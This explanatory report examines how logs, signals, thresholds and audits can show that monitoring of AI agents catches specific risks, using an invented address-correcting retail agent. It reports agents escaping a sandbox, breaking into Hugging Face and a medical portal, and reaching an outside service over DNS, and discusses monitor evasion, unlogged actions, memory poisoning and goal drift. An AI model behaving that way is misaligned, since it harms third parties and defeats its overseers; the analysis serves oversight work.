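# Observable signals as evidence that monitoring detects specific risks from AI agents

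## Agents, logs, monitors and signals

Agent monitoring means recording what an AI agent does and examining the record for signs of harm. Organisations rely on it because agents carry out long sequences of steps too quickly for people to follow, and many agents often run at once. An organisation that logs and monitors its agents can still miss a particular kind of harm, or detect it too late for anyone to act. Whether it detects the harm in time depends on how the agent works, what its log contains and what happens after an alert.

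### What an agent is

In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Willison (2025) defines a language model agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A language model by itself only produces text. A program called the harness reads that text, runs any tool the text requests (such as a program that opens a file or changes a database entry), and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next step. *SkVM* (2026) points out that the agent never touches the outside world directly, because every call passes through the harness. The harness is therefore the obvious place to keep a record, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes it responsible for logging every step, though how far a record can be trusted depends on who writes it.

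*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes one such loop. The harness loads the model's standing instructions and the available tools. It then assembles the conversation so far, queries the model, and checks whether the reply is a final answer or a tool request. If it is a tool request, the harness collects the result and condenses the conversation if it has grown too long, then begins the next round. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer. The standing instructions can include memory from earlier sessions, so text written in one run can influence the next.

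Agents increasingly take actions as well as look up information. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that the share of "action" tools, which edit files, run code or carry out financial transactions, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

The running example is an invented retailer that uses an agent to correct customer addresses. In each run, the agent receives a batch of customer records with suspect addresses, compares them with a postal register and writes corrected versions to the customer database. It also keeps notes in persistent memory, a file that later runs can read, so a note from Monday about a renamed street is available on Tuesday. The agent's changes to both the database and its notes remain after the run ends.

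### One action, from record to response

Suppose the agent overwrites a correct postcode with a wrong one. The harness has to record the write before monitoring can lead anyone to correct it. A log is a time-ordered record of the events in an agent's runs: the instructions, the model's output, and each tool call and its result. (Researchers also call the log of a single run a transcript or a trajectory.) *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that the intermediate steps matter because many failures, such as endless loops or faulty reasoning, are visible there but not in the final output.

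The contents of the log limit what a monitor or an investigator can check later. *SoK* (2026), a review of the ways to attack agents, recommends logging, among other things, the name of each tool call and hashes of its arguments and results. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data that lets an investigator confirm that a saved copy is unaltered. A monitor that compares new postcodes with the postal register needs the address itself, which the hash does not contain.

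Somebody must then use the log to compute a signal, a quantity that should change when a specific risk occurs. Possible signals include the number of database writes per hour and the share of new postcodes that do not match their street. One wrong postcode would not change the hourly count, but it might slightly raise the share of mismatches.

A monitor reads the records and raises alerts. It can be a fixed rule, a statistical detector, another language model or a person. An alert (many authors write "flag") is a notice that a case needs attention, often because a signal has reached a threshold set in advance. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), for instance, a language model estimates the probability that each transcript deserves a flag. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of harmless runs.

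Someone then reviews the alert and decides whether the postcode is wrong. If it is, someone with the authority to respond pauses the agent, withdraws its write access to the database and restores the old address. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends that operators link each detected risk to its own response, and that responses become stronger with severity, from additional logging up to isolating the system.

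### How the chain breaks

The wrong postcode stays in the database if any one of these links fails. According to The Indian Express, METR has described several ways in which an action can get past a monitor that checks single actions: it may fall outside the monitoring criteria, never reach the monitor, evade detection, or be cleared by mistake by a human reviewer. Even if the action is caught, the response may come too late.

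Gaps in the record are the hardest flaw to notice from the record itself. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) point out that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports monitoring coverage only for its most-used internal platform, and that OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, reports monitoring in "most" deployment settings. Even a good monitor would produce no signal of harm outside those boundaries.

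Even when an agent's activity is recorded, the record may not trigger a timely alert. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian medical services portal. OpenAI found this only on 11 August, in an analysis of its models' activity, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*.

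A person can also receive an alert and let the activity continue. On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious behaviour, which responders traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

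In September, an agent in training used DNS, the internet's address-lookup service, to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began the review three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Arutz Sheva's *מודל פרץ מגבלות*, which cites Fortune, adds that a mechanism meant to stop the run automatically failed, so engineers had to stop it by hand. OpenAI has since introduced a central control system that halts a model within 35 seconds, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

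Those 35 seconds are counted from the decision to intervene. Speed figures often leave out earlier delays. OpenAI writes in its account of third-party cyber evaluations that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, contained a model's unsanctioned activity on outside services within roughly one hour. That hour is counted from detection, not from the start of the activity. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose adding up three delays: from action to flag, from flag to review, and from review to mitigation.

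The chain's success rate is the product of its links' success rates. If each of the five links after the action (record, signal, alert, review, response) works in 90% of the cases that reach it, the chain deals with 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of cases. A high success rate for one link can hide this lower overall rate. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag transcripts that testers constructed to contain an attack, but not how often those transcripts pass the later filters and reach a human reviewer.

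### Recording, detecting, preventing, reconstructing

The word "monitoring" often covers several activities. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on responsible AI, defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that tracks an agent's behaviour, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or escalates to a person. An organisation can do one of these things without the others, so evidence that it does one is not evidence that it does the rest.

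Recording an event only creates a log entry. The retailer's log may hold every wrong postcode for months without anyone looking at it. A monitor or a person detects a risk by identifying the entry as an instance of that risk while the finding is still useful. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) observes that even when monitoring surfaces anomalies, the process typically stops at detection.

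Preventing harm requires the power to intervene, but it does not always require detection. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a warning may leave the hazard in place if it reaches nobody with authority to act, whereas enforced permissions can block some harmful actions without anyone having to recognise each dangerous behaviour. For example, the retailer's database could refuse any postcode that is missing from the postal register. Srikumar and Nguyen disagree with people who conclude that operators should constrain agents instead of monitoring them, because constraints depend on the designer predicting the failures, and monitoring is meant for the failures nobody predicted. Constraints and monitoring complement each other, but an organisation that relies on a constraint should test it, since the absence of alerts is little evidence that the constraint works.

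A full log is most useful for reconstructing harm afterwards. Investigators can use it to establish which addresses the agent changed, when, and what was there before. This work can be slow and expensive. OpenAI's review of its agents' past activity covers 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day, according to The Indian Express.

Developers can also test new monitors on old records. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident with its expanded safeguards, and the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain them). That was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay is good evidence that the safeguards can detect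 that one course of events, but weaker evidence that they would prevent it, because a replay does not include the people who must decide what to do, and in June the people on call had let the evaluation run.

### Counting what a monitor catches

To measure how well a monitor detects a risk, a tester needs to know from a source independent of the monitor whether the risk occurred. This knowledge is called ground truth. The tester can get it by investigating cases by hand, or by planting known failures and seeing which of them raise an alert. Each case then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the risk occurred and whether the monitor raised an alert. The counts below are invented and describe 10,000 runs of an agent, 20 of which did harm.

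| | Harm occurred | No harm occurred | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alert | 16 | 499 | 515 |
| No alert | 4 | 9,481 | 9,485 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

The detection rate is the share of real occurrences of the risk that raise an alert, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alert, here 499 out of 9,980, or 5%. The base rate is the share of all monitored cases in which the risk occurs, here 20 out of 10,000, or 0.2%.

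Only 16 of the 515 alerts, about 3%, point to real harm, even though the first two rates look respectable. A reviewer would see about 31 false alarms for every true one. This happens because the base rate of harm is low. If 200 of the 10,000 runs did harm, the same monitor would raise 160 true alerts and 490 false ones, and about a quarter of its alerts would be real. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure, because a monitor that never raised an alert would be right about 99.8% of the runs in the table.

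Ordinary operation fills in only part of such a table. Pistillo and colleagues infer from Anthropic's published figures that its monitors flag roughly 100,000 of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and that people review about 50 of those flagged. Human review therefore establishes whether the flag was correct for only about one flag in 2,000, and it does not cover the "No alert" row, where the missed cases are. Sampling activity that raised no alert can find some of them. OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that passes its first automated screen for further review, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. The next reviewer is also an AI model, so it would also miss cases in any blind spot it shares with the first screen. Sampled cases become ground truth only when somebody independently establishes what happened.

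### Three risks of the address-correcting agent

The retailer's agent could come to pursue a different goal from the one the retailer assigned. For example, it might start to empty the queue as fast as possible and mark doubtful addresses as corrected. The agent would have permission to make each of these writes. In a post on long-running models, OpenAI argues that safety for such models requires asking what outcome a sequence of actions is working toward, as well as whether each action is allowed. A signal for this risk would have to capture goal-state drift, a growing difference between the assigned goal and the goal that the agent's recorded plan or actions reveal.

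If the agent misreads one column in a batch, it can overwrite thousands of correct addresses within minutes without any change to its assigned goal. The natural signal for this kind of error is write frequency, the number of changes the agent makes to memory, files or databases in a stated period. *SoK* likewise suggests thresholds for spikes in destructive operations. But a large batch of correct updates, such as after a town renames its streets, would also raise the count.

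A single false note in an agent's memory may be the hardest case to detect. Suppose the agent writes that the postal register is out of date for one district and that the old postcodes are the right ones. This is only one write, so the frequency of writes hardly changes. In later runs, the agent reads the note and, still pursuing its assigned goal, replaces correct postcodes with old ones. Each of those runs looks orderly in the log. An attacker can cause this on purpose, and an ordinary mistake would have the same effect. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) cites memory poisoning, the planting of false content in an agent's memory, as one of the risks in a taxonomy from the security organisation OWASP. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* asks operators of persistent agents to validate the stored state as well as task performance.

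No one can check a claim that monitoring covers any of these risks unless the claim is specific. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) requires the claim to specify the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. To support a claim about detection, the retailer would also need trials in which a tester knows the truth beforehand, such as runs with a false note already in memory. What would the retailer have to observe and test to have evidence that its monitoring would detect a changed goal, a flood of wrong writes or one false note in time?

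## What a general claim of logging and monitoring leaves unproved

Suppose a customer asks the retailer whether its address-correcting agent is safe to rely on, and the retailer replies, "We log and monitor our agents." This general monitoring claim may well be true, but it does not specify a risk, signal or test. The customer still cannot tell whether the retailer would notice ten thousand wrong postcodes this afternoon. Two papers from the autumn of 2026 describe what a claim about an agent must contain before anyone can check it, and how much the available records can then prove.

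### What makes a claim checkable

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues adapt a rule from professional auditing. Under ISAE 3000, an international assurance standard, a practitioner asked to check a statement first considers whether suitable criteria exist for judging it and whether the necessary evidence can be obtained. In a claim about an agent, the policy supplies the criteria, the actions and period it covers are the subject matter, and the records, with their named writers, are the evidence.

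All of this, and the decision rule, has to be settled before anyone reads the records. Otherwise an operator could read the log first and then choose a policy that the log happens to satisfy, or a period in which it does. The claim "Our agent is safe" doesn't meet this requirement because it specifies nothing that the records could confirm or refute.

If a claim states that every action in its scope met a policy, the audit can end in one of three verdicts:

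- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one authentic action in scope violated the policy.
- **Supported:** there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each action complied.
- **Undecidable:** the records establish neither, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

An undecidable verdict describes the evidence. The agent may have behaved perfectly.

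### Why one exception can refute a claim that a thousand records cannot support

In the proof behind these verdicts, Zhao and colleagues assume that the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log and may leave actions out but never invents any. They also assume that an independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it, and that the audited party cannot alter those records. A decision rule is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

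Two different histories of the same month can produce the same log. In one, the agent sends two emails, both with permission, and logs both. In the other, it sends and logs the same two emails but also sends a third without permission and leaves it out of the log. Any rule that uses only the log must return the same verdict for both histories. "Supported" would be wrong in the second and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a sound rule can return only "undecidable".

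Refuting the claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. If the records show that the agent sent an email, and no permission on a complete list covers it, then every history consistent with those records includes a violation. To support the claim, the auditor has to rule out every history that contains an unrecorded violation, which requires evidence covering all the relevant actions. Records of a thousand permitted emails are not enough if the agent could have sent an unpermitted one by a route that leaves no independent trace.

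Signatures and hash chains, where each log entry includes the hash of the previous one, can expose later changes to existing entries, but not actions that were never logged. In an experiment that Zhao and colleagues cite, a hash chain over a harness's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications. Similarly, if only the agent's side recorded that a person approved an action, the records would also be consistent with nobody having approved it.

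Under this standard of proof, the evidence does not support the claim if even one unrecorded violation is conceivable, however unlikely. Financial auditors use samples and thresholds for how large an error must be to matter, but Zhao and colleagues use neither. A thousand matched emails are still evidence for a weaker claim, such as that violations are rare among the emails that pass through the gateway.

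Useful claims about monitoring are usually about rates. A single miss disproves the claim that a monitor catches every bulk overwrite, but not the claim that it catches at least 80% of them. Testing the 80% claim requires a number of confirmed bulk overwrites.

### One claim about email, with five states of evidence

Zhao and colleagues describe an invented firm whose document agent summarises a folder of papers and emails documents to people outside. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao and colleagues narrow this to a claim that can be checked: every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, each such email must be covered by a grant, a permission issued by the firm's authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must have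 approved it before the email was sent.

The new claim is narrower than the old one. It excludes emails without attachments and allows a person to approve documents for one recipient in batches. But it rests on three records, each written by a different system: the agent's own log, the authorization server's log of grants and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

At first the auditor has only the configuration, which shows that the agent is allowed to email any domain and that the firm has set up an approval step. The auditor cannot tell whether the March claim is true, because a configuration doesn't record what the agent sent. Much of the evidence for monitoring is of this kind, such as a screenshot showing that alerts are switched on.

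Then the auditor finds an email on which all three logs agree. The agent's log records a grant, the server's log shows that a user approved it at 10:02:11, and the gateway's log shows delivery at 10:02:15 to the same recipient with a matching attachment hash. This email met the policy, but the March claim remains unproved until someone has matched all the other deliveries in the same way.

An email sent to a press address on 6 March contradicts the claim for the whole month. The gateway logged the delivery, but the server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, contains no grant that covers it. The agent's chat interface logged a confirmation under a user's account, but P-7 required a grant, and a click in the agent's own interface does not count as one. The finding is limited to the missing grant, since the user may have fully intended to send the email.

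Another email has no grant reference in the agent's log, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour during a storage migration. The auditor finds no grant, but one may have existed, so the verdict for this email is "undecidable" rather than "violation". Losing the log is a separate record-keeping failure.

Finally, the auditor checks the agent's signed log, which passes every cryptographic test and lists three external emails with attachments. The gateway lists four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth through an unlogged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. The verdict for that email is again undecidable, but the firm learns that the gateway should record which program sent each message.

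The records in this case are invented, and Zhao and colleagues ran no agent. They have not tested the method either, but they describe a test in which someone would plant known violations among complete records, delete some of the records, and count how often auditors reach the right verdict. The case is good evidence about the logic of such claims, but it does not show how often a real firm's records would suffice.

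### Counting the records that ought to exist

The fourth email was discovered because the gateway kept its own count. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, a working paper by Brömme (2026), quantifies that comparison. It treats every piece of evidence as a claim with six parts: the event, the property the record is meant to establish, the mechanism that supports it, the assumptions behind it, what it does not establish, and the threat it addresses. For a signed and time-stamped approval, the property is that someone recorded an approval. The assumptions include that the approver's key was valid and the recording path was active. The record cannot establish whether the approver had real authority or exercised good judgement.

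Brömme applies the same reasoning to safety measures. A record that a mitigation is in place is evidence that someone documented it as implemented, but does not establish that it works. The statement "We log and monitor our agents" is at most such a record.

For the completeness of the records themselves, he proposes a coverage ratio:

C = M / N_expected

N_expected is the number of mandatory events that should have occurred under a rule defined independently of the log, such as a capture policy or workflow specification. M is the number of those events with at least one validated record in the log.

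The ratio is useful because N_expected is independent. Suppose a different team runs the retailer's queue service, which sends the agent 500 batches of addresses a day, and the capture policy requires one record of changes for each batch. Over three days, the logging gets steadily worse. The figures are invented.

| Day | Batches handed out by the queue | Batches with a validated record | C, with the expected count from the queue | C, with the expected count from the log |
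|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Monday | 500 | 500 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tuesday | 500 | 430 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Wednesday | 500 | 200 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The retailer can detect missing batches only if it takes the expected count from the queue. If it takes that count from the log, each missing batch is left out of both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so the score is perfect every day, even on Wednesday, when most of the agent's work went unrecorded.

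Low coverage also limits how many harmful batches a monitor can catch. If the monitor catches 80% of the harmful batches in the log and the gaps are random, it catches about 69% (0.86 × 0.80) of all Tuesday's harmful batches. But the gaps may not be random. A fault that makes the agent write nonsense could also make the logging fail, in which case the log would omit the batches that most need checking.

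Brömme stresses that even a score of 1.00 does not prove completeness, because it covers only the events that somebody expected. If the retailer's capture policy leaves out the notes that the agent keeps in memory, a false note about the postal register does not lower C. His model is conceptual, and he leaves it to later experiments to test whether the ratio produces useful warnings in practice.

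### What "we log and monitor our agents" leaves out

Two retailers could both truthfully say that they log and monitor their AI agent's actions. At one, an employee reads a few log entries every Friday. At the other, a program checks every new postcode against the postal register and alerts an engineer when too many do not match. If the agent overwrote postcodes in bulk with wrong ones on Monday morning, the first retailer would take four days to notice and the second a few minutes. Since the claim is true of both retailers, it cannot show that a retailer would catch such an error within minutes.

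The table lists the missing information, with invented answers for the risk that the agent misreads a column and overwrites correct postcodes in bulk.

| Missing from the statement | An answer that someone could check |
|---|---|
| Risk | The agent overwrites correct postcodes in bulk after misreading a column |
| Signal | The share of new postcodes that do not match their street in the postal register |
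| Threshold | 2% of the agent's writes in any ten minutes |
| Detection rate | 18 of 20 planted column errors raised an alert, as did 3 of 1,000 harmless batches |
| Delay | At most 11 minutes from the first wrong write to the alert |
| Response | The engineer on call suspends write access, which took 6 minutes in the last drill |

Each answer depends on the ones above it. A threshold is meaningless without a signal to apply it to, and a detection rate for misread columns would not measure how well monitoring detects false notes in memory.

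A number is not enough if nobody can tell what it measures. Zhao and colleagues show this with their benchmark of 1,187 agent configurations, which scores methods for spotting agents that have more permissions than their task needs. The F1 score it uses runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms. A set of five rules based on security guidance scores 0.654 overall, which might look respectable on its own, but a method that flags every configuration scores 0.601. On two of the benchmark's six data sources, the five rules do slightly worse than flagging everything.

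Even detailed risk registers can have the same gap as the retailer's statement. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, which helps organisations list their agents' risks and choose controls for them. Its draft register contains 46 risks. Under the category "Monitoring and Traceability", it lists delayed detection of failures because of limited monitoring, and inability to audit failures because of missing decision traces. The controls include labelling the agent's operations uniformly in its traces and reviewing the logs regularly.

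In these entries, the risk is insufficient monitoring itself. A firm could adopt the trace labels, hold the reviews and mark both entries as addressed without showing that any particular failure had become easier to notice. Elsewhere in the register, one compulsory control is to log all the model's inputs and outputs for regular review. This control is listed for both a poorly aligned model and an unreliable one, with no indication of what a reviewer should look for in either case. Another control is automated alerts when the agent's behaviour "drifts from predefined thresholds", but the firm has to decide which behaviour to measure and where to set the thresholds.

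The register goes further than the retailer's sentence because it links each risk to controls and calls for research or real cases to support each risk. For poisoned memory, it recommends filtering what the agent may write to memory and logging every change with its source. That log would contain the false note about the postal register, but someone would still have to recognise it as false. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has not yet been tested empirically.

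A control can also work as designed and still miss the threat. Writing for ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, Dhivya Balasubramanian describes the 2022 breach of Uber, which required staff to approve each login on a second device. An attacker with a contractor's stolen credentials sent repeated approval requests until the contractor approved one. Any audit that checked whether the control existed and worked would have passed it. Balasubramanian recommends asking, before an agent takes over a process, which threat originally justified a control and whether that threat still takes the same form.

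### What the rules ask for

The main legal requirement is Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers to build high-risk AI systems that can automatically record events throughout their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must capture events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, to monitoring after sale, and to monitoring by the organisation that uses the system. The article prescribes specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end time of each use and the people who verified the results.

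The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation of July 2026, postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and law enforcement, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will apply to high-risk systems that form part of regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than before, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). A retailer's address-correcting agent would probably fall outside both groups.

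Two standards are meant to fill in the detail. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical foundation, and the European draft prEN 18229-1 connects it to the Act, so that providers who follow the European standard can be presumed to comply. Neither standard was final in September 2026.

The draft standards come closest to tying a log record to a named risk. ISO's *Artificial intelligence* says the international standard is for use with a risk management system. The contents list in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes clauses on choosing which events to log, continually reassessing that choice, and events that help to analyse hazardous situations. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) reports that the European draft uses risk management to identify those events. A provider who did this well could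 trace a log entry back to a specific hazard.

The provider still has to choose which hazard to monitor and which event to log. Article 12 sets no signal, threshold or detection rate, and the European draft's contents list has no clause on false alarms or time to detection. VDE describes an international draft under which logs would include error codes, severity levels, timestamps and recovery steps, in no fixed format. These fields suit failures that the software registers as errors, but when the retailer's agent writes a wrong postcode, the database accepts it and no error is registered.

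The American drafts of 2026 address related questions. Zhao and colleagues report that a July draft on documentation from NIST, the US standards institute, covers datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work. NIST's August draft on evaluation warns that benchmarks often measure proxies. A September draft on agent identity from the IETF, which develops internet standards, requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven fields. The required fields include the action the agent requested but not the action's arguments. The retailer could meet that minimum with a record that shows the agent changed a postcode but omits the postcode itself.

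Some critics also want Article 12 to cover more. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures arise from confusion over who was responsible or from oversight that nobody exercised. In the ISACA article, Balasubramanian even writes that the Act requires documented evidence that a control maps to a current risk scenario. The text of Article 12 does not contain this requirement, so any such duty would have to come from the Act's separate provisions on risk management.

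### The case for general controls

Advocates of broad logging and general monitoring can reasonably reply that a firm can define a signal only for a risk somebody has thought of, and that agents keep failing in ways nobody had. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, argues that defenders have never had complete insight into the systems they protect and never will. Agents reduce that insight further, since they choose their own tools, revise their plans and produce changes faster than people can review them. A firm that monitored only its list of named risks would miss everything else, and an attacker could succeed through a single path the list left out.

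Investigators also need records that nobody knew would matter. In August, OpenAI could find the intrusion into the Australian medical services portal only because it had kept the records from June. If the retailer stored only hourly write counts, it might detect a bulk overwrite but could not restore any addresses. Brömme wants organisations to preserve some context and rationale beyond the mandatory events because they may become relevant later. He also notes the burdens of doing so, including storage, privacy constraints and duties to delete.

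Khoo and colleagues argue that a customised risk assessment for every agent is unsustainable in the long run. With a common set of controls, a central team can see which departments have adopted which controls, and every agent gets at least a minimum of protection. Common controls also help buyers compare firms. A buyer can ask ten suppliers whether they log every tool call, but would find it hard to compare ten sets of custom signals and thresholds. Publishing exact thresholds would also show attackers how much they can do without raising an alert.

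These are good reasons to log broadly and to run a monitor that looks for anything strange, but they do not show that the monitor would find it. In the Australian case, nearly eight weeks passed before anyone identified the intrusion. Broad logs with high coverage support only the claim that the firm can reconstruct events.

Monitoring can be tested even for risks its designers did not foresee. An outside team can plant failures without telling the designers what they are, then count how many raise an alert. The result applies most directly to the kinds of failure tested, but it is still some evidence about surprises, whereas a general claim provides none. A shared checklist compares only whether firms have controls in place, and both of the retailers described earlier could tick the box for regular log review. A shared set of planted failures would let buyers compare how well the controls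 work, and suppliers could disclose their thresholds to an auditor in confidence.

Dykstra's conditions for making partial understanding accountable include a bounded scope with stated assumptions, evidence that others can inspect, and remaining unknowns that are kept visible. Under those conditions, the retailer could keep its general monitoring and describe it honestly by publishing its test results for bulk overwrites and stating next to them that it has no tested signal for a false note in the agent's memory.

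## How a named risk is tied to a signal and a threshold

The retailer has no tested signal for a false note in its agent's memory. To find one, it has to start with the harm and work out what record the harm would leave. If it started with numbers its software already produces, such as error counts and response times, it would have no reason to think those numbers change when the harm occurs.

### From a harmful event to an alert

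The harmful event is parcels going astray because the customer database holds wrong postcodes. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) also starts from harm, using a hazard analysis method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Analysts name the losses they want to avoid, then the hazards, which are system states that lead to a loss in worst-case conditions. They then list the unsafe actions that could bring about each hazard and trace the causes of those actions. One of the paper's eight hazards is that the safeguards do not match the deployed model's actual capabilities or autonomy. No counter can measure such a state directly, so analysts have to identify the particular actions that could lead to it.

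The retailer's hazard is a memory file whose notes will lead later runs to replace correct postcodes. Such a file could arise in at least two ways. A fault could make the agent write a wrong note about every address it fails to match, producing a large number of notes. Or the agent could write a single false note, like the earlier one about the postal register. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends breaking each path to harm into separate, measurable steps. It uses fault trees, a method from aviation and nuclear power that works backwards from a failure to its possible causes.

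Next, the retailer asks what trace each mechanism leaves. Both must write to the memory file at least once, because a note can't be added any other way. That write is a necessary trace, while other traces are only frequent. For instance, the agent might often write a false note just after a failed lookup in the postal register, but it could also copy the falsehood from a customer's message. The Dutch public health institute RIVM, in its criteria for safety indicators at companies with major accident risks, asks for a causal link between the indicator and the risk, so a coincidence in last month's data is not enough.

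The metric turns the trace into a number, here the count of new notes. The exposure is the period or number of events over which the retailer counts, and it can determine whether a flood is visible. In an invented example, the agent normally writes 4 notes an hour, or about 96 a day, and the daily total often varies by 10 either way. A flood that adds about 8 notes in one hour would stand out in the hourly count but fall within the usual variation of the daily count.

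The retailer then sets the threshold. One common rule, taught in *Intrusion Detection* (Beznosov, 2012), is to alert on values more than two or three standard deviations from the mean. If the notes arrive at random with a mean of 4 an hour, the standard deviation is 2. Three standard deviations above the mean is 10, so the alert comes at 11 or more notes in an hour.

Finally, someone has to act on the alert. The retailer's engineer on call could suspend writes to memory and read the new notes. *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends automated investigation for poor performance, human review for unusual behaviour and immediate escalation for security anomalies. It also suggests metrics, such as how often an agent chooses each tool or hands a case to a person. It does not link these metrics to particular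 harms or give detection rates, so an operator who adopts them still has to do the earlier steps.

### What a breach does to a claim

Engineers of self-driving vehicles face a similar problem. They justify a vehicle's safety with a safety case, a structured argument in which broad claims rest on narrower ones and finally on evidence. Some of its assumptions may stop holding once the vehicles are on the road, so UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that such an indicator compares a metric with a threshold, and that the result bears on a specific claim in the safety case. A metric that lacks either a threshold or an attached claim is not a safety performance indicator.

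*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) includes exposure in the definition of an indicator and gives an example with illustrative numbers. An aircraft taxis by itself, using a neural network to estimate its position on the runway. A safety barrier should disengage the network if it goes wrong. The barrier works in 24 of 32 development tests, or 75%. Denney and Pai add one standard deviation of uncertainty to get about 83%, then set the indicator at no more than 2 failures in 10 taxi operations.

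Suppose the operator then delays the disengagement to free the runway sooner, and the barrier fails 4 times in 10. The indicator is breached. Combining these results with the tests lowers the barrier's estimated success rate from 75% to 71%. The failures also suggest that runway markings are obscured more often than expected. Together, the two changes raise the estimated chance of the aircraft leaving the side of the runway from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000. If the operator relaxes a second barrier as well, the estimate rises to about 24 in 100,000, fifteen times the original figure, even though no aircraft may have left the runway yet. Denney and Pai call this gradual loss of safety margin practical drift. (It concerns safeguards, unlike goal-state drift.)

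Whether a breach refutes a claim or only weakens it depends on the claim's wording. Four failures in ten operations refute the claim that no ten operations contain more than two failures. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that the barrier works 75% of the time. A barrier with that success rate would fail three or more times in about 47% of ten-operation periods, so an operator who treated every such breach as proof of decline would often be wrong.

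The reverse inference, from the absence of a breach to the truth of the claim, is even weaker. Ratiu and colleagues stress that a claim can be false without a breach of its indicator. For example, suppose the retailer claims that no false notes enter the agent's memory. Three new notes in an hour is well below the threshold, but one of them may be false.

UL 4600 distinguishes lagging indicators, which count harm that has already happened, from leading indicators, which are meant to warn of harm before it happens. Lagging indicators alone do not satisfy the standard. The retailer could count returned parcels, but by the time they came back, the wrong postcodes would have been in the database for days. Counting notes that contradict the postal register could give earlier warning.

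Ratiu and colleagues propose further indicators, called meta-SPIs, to detect when a set of indicators has itself failed. One raises an alert when a loss occurs without an earlier breach of any lower-level indicator, and another when an indicator is breached again before staff have finished analysing the previous breach. The retailer could apply the first immediately by checking, for each returned parcel, whether any alert preceded the wrong postcode. Ratiu and colleagues have yet to validate the proposal, and Denney and Pai's numbers are examples rather than field results. Both papers show how to connect a measurement to a claim, but not how well such indicators predict harm from AI agents.

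### Key risk indicators and warnings of loss of control

AI developers also use indicators to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Campos and colleagues propose pairing a key risk indicator, a measurable proxy for the level of risk, with a key control indicator, a measurable proxy for how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own, or development stops. The developer sets both thresholds to keep the risk below a stated tolerance. In the paper's fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, requires a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%.

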